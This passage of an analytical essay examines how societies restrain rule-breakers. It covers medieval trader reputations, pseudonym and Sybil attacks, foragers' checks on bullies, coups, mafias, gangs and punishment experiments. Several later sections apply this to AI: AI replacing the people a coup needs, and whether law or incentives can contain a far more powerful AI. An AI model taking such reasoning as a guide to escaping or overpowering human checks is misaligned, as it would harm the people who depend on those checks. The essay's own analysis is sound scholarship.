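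Greif uses self-interest to explain why merchants who had lost nothing would join the boycott, even if a disgraced agent offered to work cheaply. If everyone expects merchants to shun cheats, an agent known to have cheated has little to lose by cheating again, which makes him a riskier hire than one with a good name. The boycott depends on this expectation. If merchants expect only the victim to react, a past cheat is no riskier than anyone else, and they have no reason to avoid him.

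Most of these agents also entrusted goods of their own to other traders. Greif found that 71 percent of the Maghribis who appeared repeatedly in his records worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21 percent in twelfth-century Genoa. The group could therefore punish an agent by withholding what it owed him. When a merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money stopped paying him.

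Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, call this account untenable. They say that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement. In Abūn's case, they argue that his accusers had gone to court and that the damage to his reputation merely added to the legal pressure.

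Greif replies that the "court" in Abūn's letter is a mistranslation of *majlis*, which could mean almost any gathering place. He adds that the sources Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain at most four lawsuits between Maghribi merchants and their agents, and that at most six of the 745 documents in one large collection are court papers about trade disputes. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the surviving papers are a biased sample, because Muslim courts wrote in Arabic script and the synagogue mainly collected texts in Hebrew characters. Greif answers that the collection includes many legal papers about marriages, estates and property, some of them in Arabic script. If merchants had often sued their agents, he would expect more evidence of it.

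The counts can't settle the matter, as Greif recognises, because a court that deterred cheats well and an effective boycott would both result in few lawsuits. His evidence about how the courts worked is more persuasive. One merchant waited about ten years before going to court over a partner who had sent him neither money nor accounts. Yaḥyā's accuser appealed to the court several times without result, then threatened to publicise the affair among Jewish communities from east to west. Going to court seems to have been useful partly because other people heard about it.

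Greif and his critics disagree less than their tone suggests. Greif has always said that traders used courts for some purposes, such as registering agreements and settling debts. His *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* quotes his critics as saying in 2008 that the legal system was the main means of enforcement, and in 2012 that the evidence was too thin to judge its relative importance. Goldberg (2012) describes merchants who used both gossip and the law. Reputation probably did much to control distant agents, but the Maghribis always had courts available, so their case doesn't show how well reputation would have worked alone.

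### A record-keeper in place of acquaintances

The Maghribis could follow one another's conduct because they wrote to one another constantly and belonged to a fairly small community. About 15 percent of the text of their letters concerned other traders' behaviour. A large market of strangers needs some other source of information. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argue that an institution can make reputation work in such a market even if traders know very little about one another.

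Their model has a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records but cannot arrest anyone or seize goods. Before a deal, each trader can pay a small fee to ask whether the other has failed to pay damages in an earlier case. Only a trader who asked beforehand can complain to the judge if he is cheated. If the judge awards damages and the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the debt and reports it to the next trader who asks about him. That trader then won't deal with him honestly.

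With the earlier numbers, and ignoring the small fees, an honest deal is worth 4 to each trader. Suppose the damages are 5. A cheat who refuses to pay saves 5 but loses 4 on every later deal, so he pays if he expects at least two more deals. Cheating would then bring him 5 and cost him 5 in damages, leaving him with nothing instead of the 4 from an honest deal. Traders also have a reason to pay for the inquiry, because without it they lose the right to complain. They need to know only whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, not the rest of his history.

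The model drew on the Champagne fairs, where merchants from much of Europe traded in the thirteenth century. But Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, which would make them a poor example of trade without a state. The model's reasoning about incentives may still be right, but it requires an honest judge, since someone who can ruin a trader's reputation can also extort money by threatening to do so.

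### A short future, or news that doesn't travel

Reputation does little to restrain people who plan to leave trade, because a bad name among merchants won't hurt them much. One Maghribi merchant, Abraham ben Saadya, sent his brother to Fustat with a large consignment of goods. The brother became an alchemist's pupil and, in Greif's reading, saw his future in alchemy. Abraham ended up asking a court to help him regain control of the goods.

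Retirement creates the same problem, because a trader on his last deal has no later deals to lose. One partial remedy is to let him sell his business under its old name. He then has a reason to protect the name until he sells it.

News of cheating can also fail to spread because the people who know about it keep quiet. Greif cites research on a sixteenth-century Genoese family archive in which none of the thousands of letters shared details of a deal with outsiders. A victim who hopes for compensation may have reason to keep quiet, since an agent who still has work is better able to pay. On eBay, the online auction site, some early users hesitated to leave bad reviews because they feared getting bad reviews in return.

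### Cheap pseudonyms

A cheat who can change his name can escape a bad reputation without suppressing the news of what he did. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention a woman who won sympathy in an online support group by inventing an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out and drove her away, she moved on to other groups with new stories.

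Friedman and Resnick model this as a prisoner's dilemma between random partners. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, two who cheat get nothing, and a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 while the partner loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done.

If players cannot change their names, a mild punishment is enough to deter cheating. The other players punish a known cheat by cheating him for one round, then forgive him. He gains 1 by cheating but loses 2 in the next round if he is still there, so cooperation can last as long as at least half the players stay from one round to the next. A cheat who can freely change his name avoids the punishment by returning as a newcomer.

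Players could all agree to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating. In theory this would deter everyone, but one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation for the whole community. A sturdier arrangement is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time. Newcomers put up with this in order to become established, and a player who gives up an old name has to go through it again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, Friedman and Resnick's formula implies that established players have to cheat newcomers in nearly 60 percent of their meetings.

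Whenever this happens, the established player gains 1 compared with cooperation and the newcomer loses 2, so the community as a whole is worse off. If *α* is the share of players who leave each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

This is about 0.95 when a tenth leave and 0.89 when a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes and turnover below 30 percent, no other equilibrium does significantly better. The average loss is modest, but it falls mainly on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Similarly, when people trade game cards online, the one without a reputation has to send his card first and hope that the other sends one back.

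An entry fee would also discourage people from changing names, but a fee high enough to deter the rich may keep out the poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person one certified pseudonym for each community, using a form of encryption that hides which pseudonym belongs to whom. Members can stay anonymous, but they can't escape a bad record by returning under another certified name. The intermediary must still recognise anyone who has already received a pseudonym for that community, which requires a reliable register of who exists.

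### One party posing as many

A cheat with several names at once can escape his past, write his own references, outvote real members and pose as several independent witnesses. Douceur named this trick in *The Sybil Attack*, a study of peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central manager. Such a network might store a file on five machines in case one is faulty or hostile, but this doesn't help if all five belong to the same attacker.

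One defence is to make every newcomer solve a puzzle that uses up most of an ordinary computer's power. But an attacker with ten times that power can pass as ten newcomers. If the network tests newcomers one after another, even a weak machine can pass as any number of them, because it can reuse the same power for each test.

Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If the network admits anyone with three sponsors, three conspirators can sponsor any number of imaginary members. A single attacker with enough computing power to pass as three members can do it alone. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, these attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large network could realistically meet, such as all participants having nearly equal resources and taking their tests at the same time.

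This is a problem for the idea that reputation can replace the state. Villagers can see that their neighbours are different people, but a large anonymous market may need an authority to establish that two names belong to two people. Sweden does this for its residents with the personal identity numbers that made its crime figures so precise.

### What reputation requires

Reputation can stop a cheat only if people can recognize him later, others can learn what he did, and he has something to lose. This was true of Abūn, who could not easily become someone else, whose associates wrote to one another about him, and who wanted to go on trading. All three conditions may be missing when someone opens a new account on a website to make one dishonest sale.

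People must also be able to refuse to deal with the cheat. If he owns the only mill in the valley, farmers may keep bringing him their grain no matter how often he cheats them. If he commands armed men, refusing him may be dangerous.

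## How are strong individuals and organised groups kept from taking over?

A man with enough armed followers can ignore the police and his reputation, and such men have seized power in many countries. But humans lived in small groups without police for most of their existence, and bullies seem to have struggled to rule those groups for long.

### How small bands hold down a bully

Among chimpanzees, the strongest male bullies the others. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argued that people in small egalitarian societies reverse this by deliberately dominating their leaders. In a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, individually weaker people form a coalition and hold down anyone who tries to rule them.

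The !Kung of the Kalahari Desert humble successful hunters long before any of them can become a tyrant. A hunter who has killed a large animal sits down quietly and claims to have seen almost nothing. When the others come to carry the meat, they complain loudly about how thin the animal is. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to think of everyone else as his servants and may one day kill somebody, so they belittle his meat to "cool his heart". The meat belongs to the owner of the first arrow that hit the animal, and because men often trade arrows, someone else often hands out the best hunter's kill.

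If teasing doesn't work, bands have harsher methods. *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm 1999) collects examples from several continents.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ridicule | The Hadza of Tanzania laughed at a man who tried to get others to work for him |
| Disobedience | The Arapaho of North America let a chief keep his title but ignored his orders |
| Temporary exile | The Aranda of Australia sent away an older man for several weeks because he had usurped other people's ritual rights |
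| Desertion | The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent |
| Execution | The Netsilik of Arctic Canada killed a shaman who had begun to dominate them |

Execution is risky, because the first person to speak up against a killer may be his next victim, and the killer's relatives may take revenge for him. Bands often deal with the risk of revenge by agreeing on the execution and giving the job to one of the killer's own kinsmen. Other people can also get hurt, as happened in a !Kung execution that Lee describes, which was carried out on impulse in broad daylight.

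Boehm searched scores of ethnographies to find a few dozen usable reports, and he picked the most detailed ones instead of drawing a sample. He suspects that the reports understate how often bands punished bullies, because most anthropologists stayed for only a year or two and colonial governments discouraged executions. He may be right, but anthropologists on short visits could also have missed bullies who went unpunished. He describes one himself, a physically powerful shaman in Greenland who had killed several times and whose band treated him with great "respect" when Scandinavian explorers met him. Boehm guesses that somebody dealt with this man later. He says he knows of no nomadic band in which such a person ruled for life or passed his power on, and he would count a clear case as evidence against his theory.

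The method also depends on living in small nomadic bands. A band may have 30 to 50 members and only half a dozen adult hunters, so its members can reach an agreement around a few campfires. Its leader controls no store of food, and his followers can leave. Some foragers who settled in one place accepted a hierarchy, and chiefdoms with hereditary rulers began to spread about five thousand years ago.

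### Why nobody is strong enough alone

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes claimed that even the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. Forager bands use both methods. The anthropologist James Woodburn pointed out that Hadza men own weapons made for large game, and that any of them can kill a man he fears by ambushing him or attacking him in his sleep.

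This rough equality makes individual rule-breakers weak, but Hobbes thought it also made life without a state unbearable. He argued that if anyone can kill anyone, everyone has reason to strike first, and people can be safe only under a ruler they all fear. Evidence from foragers partly supports him. Their homicide rates are high, often because men fight over women, and some people have been killed trying to stop a fight. So equal vulnerability seems to prevent tyranny much better than it prevents murder.

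### Did executions change human temperament?

Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, argues that bands killed their worst bullies for long enough to make later generations tamer, much as dogs became tamer than wolves. On his account, from about 300,000 years ago people could use language to agree on a victim in advance and kill him at little risk to themselves. Hot-tempered men therefore left fewer descendants, over at least 12,000 generations.

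The fossils fit this story fairly well. Since the earliest known *Homo sapiens*, human faces have become shorter, molars smaller and bodies lighter, and archaeologists use the same changes to recognise domesticated animals. Some genetic evidence fits too. The gene BAZ1B, which influences how the face develops and perhaps temperament, works differently in modern humans than in Neanderthals.

Chimpanzees also form gangs, but the gangs don't stop strong males from bullying the others. Wrangham looked at 13 severe attacks by chimpanzees on males of their own group. The top-ranking male was among the attackers six times and the victim three times, and whoever led the gang either kept the top rank or took it. Most of the attacks seem to have grown out of an ongoing quarrel. Chimpanzees can't agree in advance on whom to attack, so a bully has little to fear from the others until he is already losing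 a fight.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how often early humans executed each other. Direct evidence of fighting doesn't help much. One comparison of fossil skulls found head injuries in about 5 percent of both Neanderthals and early modern humans, although hunting may have caused some of them. Language is another problem, because some researchers think people had to become more tolerant before complex language could develop, in which case planned executions can't have started the process. Wrangham concedes that nobody has explained why our ancestors would have been better at talking than the Neanderthals before the process began.

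Other researchers propose gentler causes, such as women choosing less aggressive men, or groups shunning bullies instead of killing them. Wrangham replies that a dominant man could take food and mates by force unless someone could stop him, and he doubts that shunning works without the threat of something worse. But he has no data on whether shunning was enough, so his argument rests on plausibility.

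*Group selection in every way except using the words*, a critique of Wrangham's earlier book *The Goodness Paradox*, argues that he relies on group selection while claiming not to. Group selection means that a trait spreads because groups that have it do better than other groups, even if the individuals who have it do worse than others in their group. Wrangham denies that he needs this, because good behaviour protects a person from execution. That explains why people would behave well, but it doesn't fully explain why anyone would volunteer as executioner, since the whole band benefits and only the volunteer takes the risk. Wrangham answers that planning makes the risk very small.

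If he is right, then containment changed people's character over thousands of generations, which partly explains why most people today are honest. But such killings would mainly have removed men who lashed out. Patient planners would have survived more often, and the executioners had to be good at planning violence.

### Acting only if enough others will

The volunteer's problem is smaller if he can find out who will join him before he acts. This is the idea behind the model in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*.

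In the model, people live in groups of 18 and can contribute to a common task. Contributing costs a person 1 and produces a benefit of, say, 4 for the group, so his own share is only 4/18, or about 0.22. A selfish person therefore contributes nothing unless he expects the others to punish him. Each group goes through the following steps:

1. Members who are willing to punish pay a small cost to signal this.
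2. Everyone decides whether to contribute.
3. Those who signalled punish anyone who didn't contribute, but only if enough other members signalled too.

The group then repeats the last two steps for about 25 rounds on average. A person who signals and finds himself alone avoids the danger of punishing by himself and bears only the burden of signalling. That burden has to be large enough to deter bluffers, who would otherwise promise to help and then let others do the punishing.

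Punishers also lose less when they act together. With the values that Boyd and colleagues use, each of *n* punishers can expect to lose 1.5/*n*². A lone punisher can therefore expect to lose 1.5, each of three about 0.17, and each of six about 0.04. The group's total expected loss falls too, from 1.5 for one punisher to 0.5 for three, because a badly outnumbered target can hardly fight back.

It is harder to explain how punishing could get started. In groups of unrelated people, the first few punishers are mostly alone, so they give something up to signal, get nothing in return and die out. Boyd and colleagues then assume that group members are slightly related, at 0.07 on a scale where full siblings score 0.5, which is their rough estimate for foragers. Rare punishers can then spread, provided that cooperation produces four times what the cooperators give up and that each punisher needs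 no more than three others to join him. If cooperation produces only twice what they give up, punishers can't get started even with this much relatedness. Once punishers are established, groups in which at least four of the 18 members punish get about two thirds of the possible gain from cooperation.

The model lets only the cooperative members gang up on others. McCabe (2014), in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, let selfish members punish together too, and found that cooperative punishers could then no longer invade the population. I think this is a serious objection to the model as an account of human origins. McCabe's assumption is also realistic, since selfish people do punish cooperators together, as when a gang beats up witnesses.

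### Offices that check one another

People in a country of millions can't settle face to face who should govern, so they hand power to officials and then have to restrain them. James Madison addressed this problem in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), one of a series of essays urging Americans to adopt their new constitution. He regarded elections as the main control on a government but wanted extra precautions in case they failed.

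Madison's solution was to divide power among separate branches and give each the means and the motive to resist the others. The means include the president's veto and the division of the legislature into two chambers. The motive is ambition. If a senator's importance depends on the powers of the Senate, he will resist a president who tries to take them, even if he cares nothing for liberty. For this to work, officials must depend as little as possible on the branches they are supposed to check for their jobs and salaries. Madison admitted that other branches would have to choose the judges, but he thought that permanent tenure would soon stop judges from feeling dependent on those who appointed them.

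The importance of this independence is easy to calculate. Suppose three offices decide by majority, and each has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt. If they go bad independently, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If a single cause corrupts either all three offices or none, the chance is about seven times as high, at 5 percent, which is the same as with only one office.

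Real offices usually fall in between. The middle row of the table assumes a 1 percent chance that a shared cause corrupts every office at once, with the rest of each office's 5 percent risk independent.

| How the offices go bad | At least two of three corrupt | At least three of five corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Partly through a shared cause | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

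Adding two offices cuts the risk by more than four fifths if the offices are independent, but by only about a quarter if they share even a modest common cause.

Political parties are one such cause. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that American politicians are mostly loyal to their party rather than their branch of government, so Congress checks the president much less when the same party controls both.

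Bribery can also disable the institutions that check power. In Peru in the 1990s, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos bribed judges, legislators and television owners, and kept careful records. From these records, the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that he paid a television owner about a hundred times as much as a judge or a politician, presumably because he feared television most. In September 2000, one small cable channel that he had not bribed broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and the government collapsed within months.

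### Why citizens have to agree on what counts as a violation

Courts and legislatures have no army, so a ruler who ignores them can stay in power unless other people stop obeying him. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler respects limits only if it is in his interest, and it is in his interest only if he expects citizens to react together when he oversteps.

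A simplified version has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. Each year the ruler can seize property worth 4 from either group or from both. A group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, the ruler loses power and seizes nothing. If only one group resists, he takes the property anyway.

When the ruler robs both groups, each wants to resist only if it expects the other to. Both groups resisting and both keeping quiet are each stable outcomes, so whether he succeeds depends on what the groups expect of each other.

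A clever ruler robs only A. Group B would then pay 1 to protect someone else's property, so it will help only if it fears that its own turn may come. Suppose that neither group will ever defend the other again once B has stood aside, and that B can expect nine more years under this ruler. If *q* is the chance in each of those years that he robs B, then B's expected loss is 9 × 4 × *q*, and helping A is worthwhile when

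36*q* > 1, or *q* > about 3%

So B doesn't have to be very afraid. But a ruler who convinces B that it is safe, or gives it a share of what he takes from A, can keep robbing A indefinitely.

The groups must also recognise the same acts as violations. If the ruler closes a newspaper, A may see an attack on its rights while B sees a sensible measure against troublemakers. A constitution helps by setting limits in advance that both groups can recognise, such as a fixed date for elections. Weingast applies the idea to seventeenth-century England, where the Tories put up with royal attacks on their Whig rivals until James II turned on them as well. The two parties then joined to replace him in 1688, and the Declaration of Rights spelled out what future kings must not do.

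*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends this reasoning to law in general. Ordinary people can punish wrongdoers by refusing to deal with them, but only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment. An institution that states the standard publicly can coordinate them, provided that its rules are clear, stable, open and general. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they can't yet say how to create such an order where none exists. Because resistance and submission are both equilibria, the theory can also explain either one afterwards more easily than it can predict which will happen.

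### Coups

A ruler's soldiers, like his citizens, each have to guess what the others will do, and plotters can exploit this. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, about half of which succeeded. He concluded that a coup is more like a coordination game among officers than a battle, since most officers care more about being on the winning side and not having to shoot at one another than about who governs.

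Plotters therefore try to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. This is why they so often seize a radio or television station, which has little military value but lets them speak to every barracks at once. If enough officers believe the announcement, they go along with the coup and it succeeds. Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they can use meetings and orders to shape everyone's expectations before any fighting starts.

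Defenders can use the same method. When Spanish officers stormed parliament in February 1981 and tanks appeared in the streets of Valencia, most commanders waited to see what the others would do. That night King Juan Carlos went on television in uniform and ordered the army to uphold the constitution. The coup was over by the following afternoon.

Some rulers protect themselves by creating rival forces, such as a presidential guard outside the army's command, so that no single general controls all the troops. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that this makes coups less likely to succeed. But setting up a new force can provoke a coup attempt, since the army can see that the force is meant to counter it.

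A successful coup needs thousands of people to obey or at least not interfere, and AI could weaken this safeguard by replacing some of them.

### Buying the state: the Sicilian Mafia

A criminal group can gain substantial power without taking over the government. The Sicilian Mafia emerged in the nineteenth century, when few Sicilians trusted the courts to protect their property. The sociologist Diego Gambetta describes its main business as selling protection to people, some of whom had no choice. It could also deliver votes, which gave politicians a reason to leave it alone.

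Containment requires that rule-breakers be uncoordinated, and mafiosi worked together. They were no stronger than other men, and neighbours often knew who they were. But anyone who testified against one of them had to fear all the others, and a friendly official might get the case dropped. Witnesses kept silent, so crimes that everybody knew about seldom led to a conviction.

Italy made progress against the Mafia when it dealt with the organisation itself. A 1982 law made it a crime to belong to a Mafia-type association, so prosecutors no longer had to connect each boss to a particular murder. In Palermo, investigating magistrates began sharing all their files, because the Mafia had killed colleagues who worked alone and whose knowledge died with them. Tommaso Buscetta, an important member, broke the code of silence in 1984 and explained how the organisation worked. In the "maxi-trial" of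 1986–87, a court convicted more than 300 defendants.

Even then, the Mafia's bosses expected the supreme court to overturn the verdicts, since one of its sections had heard most Mafia appeals and often thrown out convictions on technical grounds. But a different panel heard this case and upheld most of the convictions in January 1992. Within six months, bombs killed the two best-known magistrates, Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. The state responded by sending in soldiers and isolating jailed bosses so they could no longer give orders from prison. The Mafia still exists, but it kills far fewer people and no longer fights the state openly.

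### Outgunning the state: Haiti

Haitian politicians and businessmen spent years paying gangs to deliver votes and protect their property. The gangs later earned enough from kidnapping and road tolls to do without these patrons, and they bought military-style rifles smuggled in largely from the United States. If each gang counts as one rule-breaker, the first precondition to fail was that rule-breakers be *individually weak*, because a single gang could hold its neighbourhood against the police.

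For a while, the gangs at least fought one another, but in February 2024 the two main alliances joined forces as Viv Ansanm ("Living Together"). They attacked police stations and the airport and freed more than 4,000 prisoners. They also kept the prime minister, Ariel Henry, from returning from a trip abroad, and he resigned.

By mid-2025, the United Nations estimated that gangs controlled about 90 percent of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince. By October, fighting had driven about 1.4 million people from their homes, roughly one Haitian in eight. In January 2026, the UN reported more than 8,100 killings across the country between January and November 2025, and thought the true number was higher because its staff couldn't reach many gang-controlled areas.

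Foreign help has been slow. A Kenyan-led police mission was supposed to have 2,500 officers but never had much more than 1,000. In September 2025, the UN Security Council authorised a larger force of up to 5,550 people. The government has also used armed drones against the gangs, and these strikes have killed hundreds of people, including children. The government's task is harder than Italy's was in Sicily, because Italy always had an army that could go anywhere on the island.

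### El Salvador's mass arrests

El Salvador shows that a state can win back territory from gangs quickly. For decades, MS-13 and Barrio 18 extorted money from shops and bus drivers and decided who could enter many neighbourhoods. In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, President Nayib Bukele's government declared a state of emergency and began mass arrests. By early 2026 it had arrested more than 90,000 people, about 1.4 percent of the population.

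According to official figures, homicides fell from more than 6,600 in 2015 to 1,147 in 2021 and fewer than 100 in 2025. Most of this fall came before the emergency, and the United States has accused Bukele's government of achieving part of it through a secret deal with the gangs, which the government denies. The official count also excludes people killed by the police. Still, few observers doubt that the arrests broke the gangs' control over daily life.

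The gangs were easier targets than Haiti's. They had fewer heavy weapons, the army and police were intact, and many members had tattoos that identified them. The government also avoided enforcement swamping, mainly by dropping the slow work of proving each person's guilt. Police could hold people for 15 days without charge, sometimes based on an anonymous tip, and a new law allowed courts to try hundreds of defendants at once. The government has acknowledged releasing about 8,000 innocent people. Human rights groups have documented more than 400 deaths in custody, and some prisoners have waited years for a trial.

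In May 2021, before these abuses, Bukele's party used its new majority in the legislature to dismiss the attorney general and the judges of the constitutional court, who might have stopped them. The replacement judges let Bukele run for a second consecutive term, although earlier courts had held that the constitution forbade it, and in July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. One party now controls all the offices that are supposed to check one another. Citizens are unlikely to react together either, since most of them don't seem to see a violation, and Bukele won about 85 percent of the vote in 2024.

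## Do institutions work on selfish people, or only where most people are honest?

In May 2021, El Salvador's legislature replaced the judges of the country's constitutional court. A court can restrain a president only if its judges will rule against him and other people will act on the ruling. All of them may do this out of self-interest or because they think it is right. If self-interest is enough, well-designed institutions could contain any number of selfish people, but if some people must also act from conscience, even excellent rules would fail in a population of rule-breakers.

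### The case for an honest majority

Byrnes thinks institutions depend mostly on people's consciences. He argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that checks and balances alone have never made a society stable. He says almost everyone takes pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish people who break them. In his view, this makes it hard but possible to reach a point where 99 percent of police officers, judges, soldiers and tax inspectors are honest and can find and remove the rest.

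To show how much people rely on this, he imagines a society in which anyone may be a thief. A homeowner who buys a burglar alarm has to trust the installer. The alarm company may have a good reputation, but the people who vouch for it could be its accomplices. The same doubt applies to whoever counts votes, guards weapons or programs the website that collects taxes.

Some designers of cryptocurrency systems try to build organisations on the assumption that nobody is trustworthy. Byrnes notes that in about a decade these organisations have achieved little outside cryptocurrency, and that hackers have occasionally stolen huge sums from them. Software can enforce a rule about who owns a digital token, but if a bet depends on who won an election, somebody has to tell the software who won.

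A simple calculation supports his worry. Suppose that a criminal case passes through several officials, that any of them can stop it for a bribe, and that each one's honesty is independent of the others'.

| Share of officials who are honest | Chance that a case gets past three officials | Chance that it gets past five |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% |

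If half the officials were corrupt, a criminal who could afford the bribes would cut his risk of conviction by seven eighths, even if only three officials handled his case, and most deterrence would disappear.

Byrnes's real-life evidence is thinner. He says that a former boss of his, whom he considers a high-functioning sociopath, is now head of research at a major American university and has held powerful government appointments. This is a single case and an amateur diagnosis, though it fits the suspicion that patient rule-breakers end up in offices rather than prisons. Byrnes also points to failed attempts at nation-building, in which a good constitution did not make a corrupt and distrustful country function like Switzerland. But bad incentives could explain those failures too. A judge who disapproves of bribery may still take bribes because his salary is months late or because he expects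 the new state to collapse.

The 99 percent figure is Byrnes's estimate, and he cites no source. He describes the remaining one percent as sociopaths and similar people, and that share roughly matches the research on severe psychopathy. But a person can have a conscience and still take a bribe, especially if all his colleagues do. The figure is a plausible guess at how many people care about norms at all, but it doesn't measure how many would make honest judges.

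### The case for incentives

In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among robots in the future to moving abroad. People choosing a new country would look for work, low prices and safety from theft and violence. Few would look at a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson concludes that if robots get what they want mainly by trading, people shouldn't much care what the robots want. He argues that humans should put more effort into creating law that both sides accept than into giving robots the right values.

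But Hanson asks for *law-abiding* robots, and respect for the law is itself a value. He says people try to raise their children to have it, so he doesn't seem to be relying on incentives alone.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett relies on them more heavily. He sets out his view in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which proposes legal rights for AI systems, and in a later exchange with Byrnes. He says people with different goals mostly live together in peace because violence and fraud are usually poor ways to get what one wants. He imagines an AI about as capable as a human that cares only about having more paperclips. If it steals, someone may shut it down before it gets any more, but if the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy them.

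Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational states with conflicting aims should still usually prefer a settlement to a war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 20. Fighting is then worth

0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30

to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. If they fight anyway, something has prevented a deal. One side may have bluffed about its strength, for example, or neither may trust the other to keep its word.

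But the settlement depends on how strong the two sides are. If one state would win 95 percent of the time and the war would cost each side only 1, the stronger state will accept nothing less than 94, which leaves the weaker state 6 at most. Byrnes objects that such a "negotiated solution" is what people normally call extortion. He adds that an agent who can do harm in secret doesn't need to negotiate.

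*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, starts from a similar calculation. It suggests that, at first glance, a powerful agent gains by taking a weaker one's property whenever the property is worth more than the resources needed to seize it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. Its author had expected law to stop protecting humans once AI became far more powerful than they are, but has somewhat changed their mind. On either calculation, trade is safest when agents are individually weak, because robbing one another then takes a lot of resources.

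Barnett concedes that his argument doesn't cover agents whose final goals are destructive. If an AI wants to steal for the sake of stealing, property rights won't satisfy it. Barnett thinks such agents are a small subset of all possible agents. But nobody knows how to count possible agents, and the ones that matter are those that people actually build.

Byrnes and Barnett also disagree about why people so rarely plot against one another. Barnett says such plots are rare because they usually fail. He adds that cheating spreads when it works, as it did when students discovered that ChatGPT could write their essays. Byrnes answers that most people never look for a profitable crime, so they don't know how many they could get away with. We can't settle this by observing everyday life, because most people have both a conscience and something to lose. Experiments can change the incentives while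 keeping the people the same.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens, which were worth real money, and chose how many to keep and how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it cost the contributor 0.6 on balance but brought the group 1.6 in total. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. But a student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything ended up with

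20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44

The students played ten rounds like this, and ten more in which they could see what each member had contributed and pay to punish one another. Each punishment point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round. A student paid 1 token to give someone one point and 4 tokens to give someone three. A single student could make free riding unprofitable by giving three points, which would cut the free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, less than he would have earned by contributing.

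The students contributed and punished, which they would not have done if all of them were selfish and knew it. A purely selfish student would not pay to punish anyone in the last round, since he could gain nothing from it afterwards. With no threat of punishment, nobody would contribute in that round, so punishing in the round before would also gain nothing, and so on back to the first round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, all rounds | With punishment, last round |
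|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5 percent of students contributed everything in the last round with punishment. Without it, 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended, so the threat of punishment mattered.

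Many of the students had some goodwill, but it wasn't enough to keep contributions up. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to the many people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute a little less than the others. If everyone gave 80 percent of the previous round's average, for example, contributions would fall from 10 tokens to below 2 within eight rounds.

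So Barnett is right that incentives can change behaviour quickly, but the incentive in this game existed only because some students would pay to punish. Sigmund (2007) points out that when players never meet again, a punisher who gets a free rider to contribute helps only the free rider's future partners. Anger seems to have been a large part of the punishers' motive, since Fehr and Gächter found that free riding provoked strong negative emotions in contributors.

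But players can cooperate in this game even if far fewer than 99 percent of them are public-spirited. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which even a minority of fair-minded players can sustain full cooperation if they can punish others. Without punishment, a selfish minority can ruin cooperation for a fair-minded majority. So the same mixture of people can succeed or fail at cooperating, depending on whether the rules allow punishment.

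### When people punish the contributors

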